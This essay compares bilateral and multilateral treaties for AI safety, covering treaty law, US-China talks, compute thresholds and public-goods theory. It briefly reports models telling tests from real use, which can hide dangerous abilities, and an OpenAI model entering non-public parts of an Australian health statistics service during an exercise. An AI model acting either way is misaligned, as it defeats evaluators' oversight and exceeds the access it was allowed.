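# Multilateral versus Bilateral Treaties for International AI Safety Commitments

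## What makes a treaty bilateral or multilateral?

International AI safety commitments are promises that governments make to one another about how the companies and agencies under their authority develop and use advanced artificial intelligence. Two governments can make these promises in a bilateral treaty. The most obvious pair is the United States and China, whose developers build most of the leading models. Governments can also write common rules in a multilateral treaty and invite many states to join. Diplomats have long used both kinds, but bilateral treaties are far more common. *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law* (2008), by the legal scholar Gabriella Blum, reports that in 2007 the United Nations listed about 50,000 treaties between two states and about 3,500 intended for universal membership. Blum thinks the list probably missed two-thirds of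 the bilateral treaties in existence.

### Treaties, catastrophes and training runs

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. A state is a party once it has accepted the obligations and the treaty is in force for it. A treaty gives other states, called non-parties, no duties or rights without their consent. An AI treaty between the United States and China would therefore not bind France or the United Arab Emirates. Parties must perform their treaties in good faith and cannot use domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. That rule matters for AI because treaties bind states, but private companies train most of the leading models. A party would therefore need domestic laws strong enough to make those companies comply.

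*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists several reasons governments might want such a treaty, including rising unemployment and three kinds of catastrophic risk: AI that acts on its own against human interests, misuse such as engineered pandemics, and military AI that upsets the balance between great powers.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes this definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the experts judged that AI systems at the time could not yet cause such an event but were improving at relevant skills, such as operating autonomously. They also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use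 more often, which could cause testing to miss dangerous abilities.

Mass-casualty misuse means that a person or group uses AI to make a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. The same experts report that in 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

A race between states could also end in war. Great powers keep the peace partly through mutual deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could strike back. A government that expects a rival's next AI system to leave it unable to retaliate has a reason to act before that system arrives. Even without a war, a government or company in a hurry has a reason to skimp on safety work.

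Many proposals for AI treaties would limit training, the process in which a model learns patterns from very large collections of data. A frontier training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves one of the most capable AI models of its day. The definition includes improvements because developers now get much of their progress from further work on a model after its initial training. The research group Epoch AI uses a measurable rule, counting a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by computation when it came out.

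The usual measure of a training run is the total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, states that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard processor for AI, need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same 16 chips would need nearly a thousand years to perform that many. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so figures like these soon become outdated.

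A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a treaty would regulate or ban an AI training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Their outright bans start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, depending on the proposal. Based on compute alone, two would have banned Grok 4, and the other two would have allowed it under a licence or monitoring.

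### Counting the states or looking at the rules

The most obvious difference between bilateral and multilateral treaties is the number of parties, which international law takes into account for some purposes. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, meaning a serious violation, the other may end the treaty. All the remaining parties must agree to end a multilateral treaty for everyone on that ground. But the legal definition of a treaty doesn't depend on the number of parties, as Blum points out, and neither form ranks above the other in law.

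In 1990, the political scientist Robert Keohane defined multilateralism as the coordination of national policies among three or more states. John Gerard Ruggie objected in *Multilateralism* (1992) that counting states alone lets in arrangements that scholars had always regarded as bilateral. His definition keeps the minimum of three states but also requires them to coordinate through "generalized" principles of conduct. These principles prescribe how to behave in a whole class of situations, regardless of the parties' particular interests or the strategic pressures of the moment. In the bilateral form, states settle their relations case by case, based on those interests and pressures.

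His clearest example of the bilateral form is the system of separate trade agreements that Hjalmar Schacht, who ran economic policy for Nazi Germany, built with foreign governments from 1934. The system included far more than two countries, but each agreement was between Germany and one partner, and fixed which goods they would exchange, in what quantities and at what price. Payment bypassed the currency markets. A German importer paid marks to the German central bank, the foreign seller collected local currency from its own central bank, and the two governments negotiated the total they would clear this way. Germany often bought more from a partner than it sold, which left the partner with a claim it could use only by investing in Germany or buying German goods at inflated prices. Many of the partners were small, weak states in East Central Europe, the Balkans and Latin America, and the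 arrangement made them dependent on Germany as both buyers and sellers.

Ruggie observes that Schacht's method would have remained bilateral even if Germany had extended it to every country, because each deal applied only to the partner and products named in it.

Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that Western states built after the Second World War, also did much of their bargaining in pairs, but GATT's rule of most-favoured-nation treatment obliged each member to give every other member the best terms it gave to any. If one country agreed to cut its tariff on another's steel from 20 to 10 per cent, it had to charge all members 10 per cent.

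A treaty between two states can start a multilateral system. In 1860 Britain and France signed the Cobden-Chevalier Treaty, which lowered tariffs between them and included an unconditional most-favoured-nation clause, which required each to give the other any better terms it later agreed with a third country. Other European governments negotiated similar treaties with the same clause. Together these treaties produced a multilateral trading order, although several of the statesmen involved, including Bismarck, thought of them as ordinary bilateral diplomacy.

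Ruggie's other contrast comes from security. Take three states, A, B and C. In an alliance, A promises to defend B if C attacks. Under collective security, A also promises to defend C if B attacks. A cannot regard B as more of an ally than C, since nobody knows in advance which of them will start a war. In Ruggie's account, the difference between an alliance and collective security doomed the League of Nations in the US Senate, where Senator Henry Cabot Lodge feared limitless entanglements and preferred a specific guarantee to France against Germany. No pure collective security system has ever existed. NATO is a partial example, since its members promise to respond to an attack on any of them, in principle whoever the attacker is, although for decades they had one adversary in mind.

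The same difference would arise in an AI treaty. The United States and China could promise each other to keep their training runs below some limit, and each would watch the other. If the limit were a general rule instead, the United States would also have to respond to violations by Britain or Japan, on the same terms as violations by China.

One of the definition's two corollaries is indivisibility, which means that a harm to one member, or a breach by one member, counts as a matter for all. In Ruggie's view, states create indivisibility by acting as if it already existed, as when they treat a war against one as a war against all. Whether catastrophic AI risk suits that treatment is therefore a separate question.

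Diffuse reciprocity, an idea Ruggie takes from Keohane's *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), is the expectation that benefits will roughly even out across the group and over time. Bilateral arrangements instead rely on specific reciprocity, in which named partners balance particular concessions against each other.

### Many pairs, and groups of a few

Suppose the United States signed separate AI safety treaties with a hundred countries, offering advanced chips to one and help with security testing to another. The hundred partners would owe one another nothing under these treaties. The 101 states form 5,050 pairs, and the treaties would create duties in only 100 of them, while common rules would create duties in all of them. The network would not become multilateral even if the partners signed individually tailored treaties covering the other 4,950 pairs, because a breach of any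 one treaty would still concern only the two states that had signed it.

Investment law has grown in something like this way. Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty in 1959, and states have since concluded about 3,200 investment treaties, by the count in Mortenson's *International Investment Law*. Most of these have only two parties, but *Multilateral Principles in a Bilateral World* (Mistelis and Rao, 2021) finds that investment tribunals usually interpret even a two-state treaty as part of a multilateral system. Tribunals can evidently develop a common standard from separate treaties, at least where the texts are similar and the same kind of tribunal hears the cases. Each state still owes its duties to its treaty partner.

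Conversely, an agreement among three states may not be multilateral in Ruggie's sense. His example is the League of the Three Emperors, which linked Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia in the late nineteenth century. He regards it as only a set of traditional alliances, with no general principle binding all three on every occasion. An AI agreement could have the same structure. If the United States promised chips to India, India promised China access to its data centres, and China promised the United States to cap its training runs, the agreement would consist of three separate bargains even if all three states signed the same document.

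A generally worded rule can still burden its parties unequally. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would apply to every party and pass Ruggie's test, since it covers a class of actions and names no state. But a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, and few countries have companies that could come near the limit, so most parties would be giving up something they could not do anyway. Ruggie warns that his definitions are formal and that real cases seldom fit them completely.

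Small-group agreements, which a few chosen states make among themselves, fall between bilateral treaties and treaties open to all states. Writers on diplomacy call them minilateral or plurilateral. Blum calls them limited multilateral treaties, a middle category, and reserves the plain word "multilateral" for treaties that invite every state to join. Ruggie does not require a treaty to be open to every state, so a small group may or may not count as multilateral in his terms. By his definition, NATO is largely multilateral among its members, but the League of the Three Emperors was not. A treaty open to every state may still have few parties. The 1979 agreement on the Moon and other celestial bodies had 13 when Blum wrote.

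A treaty to limit frontier AI could well begin with a mid-sized group like this. Finke examines a scenario in which the NATO countries and China sign, while some states with smaller but real AI capacity stay out. The signatories would include the two leading AI powers, which might care most about what each gets from the other, and about thirty other governments with their own reasons to worry about a catastrophe that began elsewhere.

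A government considering such a treaty faces three questions. Which safety commitments need common rules for many states, and which can two states settle between themselves? Can the parties verify that others are keeping to a limit on frontier training runs? What happens to the agreement when they disagree about the facts?

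## What have states agreed on AI so far?

Governments have agreed to discuss AI risk far more often than they have agreed to limits on AI. The promises between the United States and China are political, so either government could drop them without breaking international law. The main treaty specifically on AI concerns human rights and excludes national defence.

| Item | Who takes part | Commitment | Legally binding? | Checks |
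|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | US, China | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | None |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | US, China | Exchange views on risks and benefits | No | None |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | US, China | Set up a line for AI incidents | No | None |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | US, China | Humans take part in military decisions that involve AI | No, and unwritten | None |
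| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify, and the EU | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, once in force | Parties report to a joint conference |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | Yearly scientific report and yearly meeting | No | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Nine founding countries and the EU | Joint work on testing methods | No | None |
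| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China | Not settled | No | None |

### Between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in May 2024. The meeting produced no substantive agreement, and *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* (Geopolitechs) compares it to setting up a table. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Centrum.cz). Their agreement covers only that decision, and neither side offered the other a way to check it. Official talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years.

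Donald Trump and Xi revived the US-China talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led it. Having the same officials handle tariffs and AI makes it easy to trade one for the other. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that governments should not barter tariff truces and chip access for promises about shared risks.

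Xi visited Washington a few days later, and each government published its own account of what the two leaders had agreed. Both accounts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. But the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use its term, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

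The two governments probably mean the same technology, since Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. But researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people in almost every field. Someone who read the American text that way could argue that the channel doesn't cover an incident involving an ordinary chatbot or coding agent. Diplomats can hold useful talks without agreeing on a definition, but a treaty would need one that both governments accept.

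The two sides' accounts also differ on the agenda. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary did not list either topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

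Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Neither government included this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. In the more general Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

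Bessent's own account leaves the scope of the agreement between Trump and Xi unclear. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the later wording, a general could approve an offensive and leave software to pick each target. Centrum.cz also asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, as TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

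The understanding is unwritten, so the Vienna Convention does not cover it. The convention does not rule out binding spoken agreements, but nothing Bessent reported suggests that either president meant to take on a legal duty. The understanding is still broader than the 2024 promise because it covers more than nuclear weapons.

The US and Chinese governments scheduled another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Their militaries' working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 3 December 2026) reports that the militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and that Trump and Xi were days away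 from their fourth meeting of the year.

### What the incident channel still lacks

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, Chinese officials might have seen only an intrusion from American computers. The US government could have explained the intrusion only if OpenAI had already told it what happened.

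Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and China would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and find technical staff to run their AI incident channel, perhaps at their existing AI safety institutes. The September agreement settled none of this publicly. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

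The threshold would determine which incidents the channel covers. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would include the Australian case. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian case would probably fall below that threshold. Before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats, which would leave much to each government's judgment.

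A low threshold would produce more alerts and require companies to hand over more information, some of it sensitive, but a high one could leave out the small, puzzling intrusions that a rival is most likely to mistake for an attack. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

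Some Chinese commentators want more than a telephone line. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, spoke to people involved in the talks. Its post about the November round, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, argued that the two countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. It said they should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens when a government fails to report. The last item is the most demanding because it would create consequences for not reporting, which requires some way to detect unreported incidents.

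American experts expect less. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations will allow. Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He adds that Trump has more room to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead.

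### Among many states

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The declaration recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but it created no legal duties. The consensus behind it was fragile. At a follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

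The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, went further and wrote a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among the ten that signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. China has not signed. Signing does not commit a state to carry out the convention. To enter into force, it needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. This had not happened by the end of 2025.

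Parties to the convention must ensure that public authorities, and companies working for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from other private companies' use of AI, but can choose how. Each party must assess and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Governments report on their own performance to a conference of the parties, which reviews the reports but has no inspectors.

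Three exclusions make the convention a poor tool against catastrophic risk. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore complete a frontier training run before most of the convention's duties applied to the model.

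The United Nations has chosen to inform governments about AI rather than bind them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on the evidence. The panel may not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The same 2025 resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all UN members, and scheduled the first one for Geneva in July 2026. If rival governments come to trust the panel, it could give them a common account of the risks, which they would need before agreeing on where to set limits.

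Technical cooperation takes place in a smaller group. Government bodies that test advanced models formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network cannot order a developer to submit a model. China's absence is a larger gap, because Chinese scientists would not automatically accept a method that American and British scientists trust.

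Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China has offered Shanghai, where he announced the idea, as its headquarters. The plan emphasises access to AI, especially for developing countries, more than limits on it. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), which China hosted, similarly calls open source and openness "vital pathways" to inclusive development. This approach could attract many governments that have no frontier developers. But openness is hard to reconcile with strict limits on the most capable models, since no government can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public.

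### What each government objects to

The Trump administration accepts talks with China but rejects international control. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he conceded that AI had "some bad elements" and needed watching. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, had already written after the September agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration also planned to press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies. The G20's leaders meet in Miami in December 2026.

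Trump's stated reasons are that regulation would hamper innovation and make the United States lose its lead. These apply to a strict bilateral treaty as much as to a multilateral one, because a cap on American training runs would slow American companies however many states signed it. The objection to new oversight bodies applies most to a multilateral treaty with its own inspectorate. But Trump has not ruled out every safeguard. After Shenzhen, he said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

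China, by contrast, supports international governance in principle, but suspects that other governments will use safety as a reason to hold it back. In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always be under human control. In the same remarks he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. The complaint is aimed at the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China on security grounds. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chinese officials have reason to ask whether a compute threshold would protect everyone or make permanent a US lead that export controls helped to create.

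Trump dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China catch up, while Chinese state-backed media described similar warnings from Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, as a tactic to help the United States. According to ChinaTechNews, the rhetoric softened before the September agreement.

The US and Chinese governments are both reluctant to answer to international bodies. On the day of the Shenzhen talks, Trump and Xi joined the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in declaring state consent "of paramount importance" and warning international courts not to abuse their jurisdiction. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) discusses the text, and none of the lines it quotes concerns AI. Still, governments that insist on consent in this way are unlikely to let an AI inspectorate into their data centres without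 some control over its access.

### Limits on training runs

No international agreement yet bans AI training runs or caps their size. All treaties with compute thresholds are still proposals. The closest existing law is the European Union's AI Act, which binds the EU's 27 member states and applies to companies that put models on the European market. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

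That threshold triggers duties but does not forbid anything. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about fifty times as much computation, and the Act would have let xAI use more. The law also relies on a company wanting to sell in Europe, so a developer that trained a model elsewhere and kept it for internal use could largely avoid it. The practices on Bessent's agenda would not restrict training either. Tests before release begin once a developer has a model to test, after most of the computation is done.

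## Is catastrophic AI risk indivisible?

No country can keep the worst harms from AI inside its own borders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists this among the reasons researchers prefer international agreements to domestic regulation. Cross-border harm alone does not establish that the risk is indivisible, or that only a treaty among many states can deal with it, because indivisibility is, according to Ruggie, "a social construction, not a technical condition" and depends on how states choose to behave. He concedes in a footnote that nuclear weapons, economic interdependence and other technical facts probably affect what states construct. AI may well be such a fact, but states would still have to choose to treat its risks as indivisible.

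People arguing about AI often conflate three questions: whether the harm would reach everyone, whether any one state could cause it, and whether states have agreed to treat it as everyone's concern. Only that agreement makes a risk indivisible in Ruggie's sense.

The answers can differ, as they did when SARS broke out in China in 2002. The economist Scott Barrett discusses the case in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, which helped SARS later spread around the world within weeks. China had no legal duty to report it, because the international health rules of the time required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The disease threatened every country, but states had not made reporting it a common obligation. Collective security can produce the opposite result,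 making a border war between two small states everyone's concern even if the fighting would never reach anyone else.

### Loss of control, misuse and racing

Loss of control is the AI risk that most plausibly endangers everyone. Some experts believe it could lead to human extinction, although Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely or how close such an event is. Smaller incidents would not affect everyone. For example, the OpenAI model that entered an Australian health statistics service in June 2026 affected one agency in one country. A catastrophe could begin wherever someone trains or runs a sufficiently capable system, so one state could cause it alone.

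The Bletchley Declaration is not binding, so governments have not yet agreed to treat loss of control over AI as a matter for all countries. Scientists went further at a 2024 meeting in Venice, described in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and called on states to recognise AI safety as a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country, including those that do not help pay for it.

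How far the harm from misuse spreads depends on the weapon. An engineered virus could spread around the world, but a chemical attack might kill thousands in one city and nobody abroad. Either could start in a single country, and the attackers would only need to use a capable model, not train one. Governments acting alone have a weak incentive to prevent such attacks. Barrett points out that a country guarding against bioterrorism gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit and cannot rely on others to be equally careful. He therefore expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

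Racing differs from both because no state can race alone. A race that ended in war or loss of control could harm everyone, but only the competitors can stop it. If the United States and China were the only ones racing, they could end it between themselves.

### Barrett's types of public good

Barrett sorts global public goods by whose efforts determine whether the world gets them. The table lists four of the types he uses in the chapter and in his book *Why Cooperate?*, each with a possible AI counterpart.

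| Type | Success depends on | Example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating smallpox | No country lets a dangerous system escape control |
| Single best effort | The country or group that does most | Inventing a polio vaccine | A reliable method for controlling advanced AI |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all countries' efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Shared standards for safety testing |
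| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | No race to build superintelligence |

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good because as long as the disease survived in any country, the others had to keep vaccinating. Smallpox still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. Eradicating it cost about $100 million more than continued control, spread over roughly ten years, and has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Barrett puts the benefits at 459 times the cost. Even so, the programme nearly failed. Rich countries gave little beyond their compulsory contributions, although some of the poor countries where the disease remained could not eliminate it without help.

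AI is a harder problem than smallpox for two reasons. Smallpox only had to be eradicated once, whereas countries would have to keep AI safe every year. The last country to act may also have the opposite incentive. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to finish, because it could then stop vaccinating. If every other country stopped building more capable AI, the last one might gain a great deal by continuing. In Barrett's terms, eradicating smallpox was mainly a problem of coordination, in which each country wants to do its part if the others do theirs. A halt to AI development could be a prisoners' dilemma, which requires enforcement because each country prefers that only the others hold back.

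Writers disagree about which type of public good AI safety is. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the weakest-link, single-best-effort and aggregate-effort types to different parts of AI safety. It argues that unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, so every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI needs basic safety capabilities and monitoring. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, instead treats the technical problem as a single best effort and the race to develop superintelligence as a matter of mutual restraint. It assumes that governments, not companies, lead that development.

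These views may be compatible, as the case of polio suggests. Researchers in one country, the United States, developed the vaccines that the whole world now uses, but eradicating the disease requires every country to eliminate it. Similarly, one laboratory might discover how to control advanced AI, but the discovery would protect everyone only if every capable developer used it. Sharing the discovery could also be risky. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety research often improves a system's capabilities as well, which gives governments a reason to keep it from rivals.

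Barrett also doubts that a treaty suits a weakest-link good, because states are free not to join. By contrast, the World Health Organization's regulations bind all its members except those that explicitly reject them. If AI safety depended on every country, the states that mattered most might still not join a treaty that was open to all.

### How the odds change with more states

Suppose that two states can each cause an AI catastrophe, and that each has a 99% chance of avoiding one in a given year. The chance that both avoid it is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. If eight more states could also cause a catastrophe, and each had a 95% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all ten would do so is 0.99² × 0.95⁸, or about 65%. If those figures stayed the same for ten years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about 82% with the two states alone and little more than 1% with all ten.

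These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. If the two leading states became perfectly safe, the yearly figure for all ten would rise only from 65% to 66%. If they instead helped the other eight reach 99%, it would rise to about 90%. So even a leading state that cared only about its own survival would have a reason to pay for safety in other states.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that a failure in one state doesn't change the chance of failure in another. This is doubtful for AI, because states that copied the same flawed safety method would tend to fail together. If failures overlapped as much as possible, the ten states would have a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the same as the least safe state alone. If failures never overlapped, the individual risks would add up to 42%, leaving a 58% chance. For two states the range is only 98% to 99%, so the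 assumption matters much more when many states are capable.

The example also keeps each state's risk fixed. In a race, new competitors could push the leaders to take fewer safety precautions, which would lower their own 99%.

### Which states are capable?

The answer depends on whether a state has to train a frontier model to cause a catastrophe or only use one.

Very few countries train frontier models. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, updated in August 2026, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated training computation in Epoch AI's database of notable models. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

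China's share of the world's AI computing power is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimated that China had 15% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of that year, not counting smuggled chips. Smuggling could account for much of the difference. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of China's total. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

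A country can also have many chips without having many in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Countries other than the United States and China may still have enough hardware for a large training run. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 56,000 H100 chips for 100 days, at the chip speed given in the draft treaty on superintelligence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's figures for national shares apply to that total, these other countries have about 3 million between them. That capacity is spread over many sites, and American cloud companies own some of it, but a determined government might gather enough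 to repeat a 2025 training run.

Catching up with the newest models would be much harder. If training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, a frontier run in December 2026 needs about ten times as much computation as Grok 4 did. A government would also need skilled engineers and suitable data. The evidence therefore suggests that two states can train frontier models today, and perhaps a few more could with a large national effort. The number could plausibly reach ten in the future.

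Using a powerful model is far easier, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In May 2026, Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

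Even a model that trails the frontier can do damage. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to study security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

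For misuse, then, the capable states include nearly every country where people have computers and an internet connection. Far fewer states host the developers that publish strong models, and those states could prevent some misuse by agreeing to stop publication, but this would protect only against future models. Once people everywhere have copies of a model, preventing its misuse becomes a weakest-link problem.

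Loss of control falls in between. It could happen during a frontier training run or a developer's internal tests of a new model, which few states can conduct. It could also happen when someone gives a downloaded model enough tools and freedom to act. Training and use overlap, because a team can download an open-weight model and improve it with much less computation than training one from scratch would take. If today's open-weight models are too weak to escape human control, the number of states that could cause such a catastrophe is still small, but it could grow within months of a frontier model becoming capable of escape.

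### When governments disagree about the risk

Critics can accept these facts and still deny that AI risk is indivisible, because governments weigh the risk differently. Blomquist and colleagues observe that a state may fear a competitor having advanced AI more than it fears AI itself. Developing countries may worry that safety rules will slow their growth. A government that thinks loss of control is very unlikely has little reason to treat another country's training run as its own problem.

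The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) raises a related objection in his review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*. He argues that the idea of a public good works best for outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. He thinks Barrett applies it too broadly by including bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, since people disagree about whether these practices are harmful. Preventing human extinction would easily pass Anomaly's test, but a cap on training runs might not, because a government could believe that it would lose medical advances or military security for very little protection.

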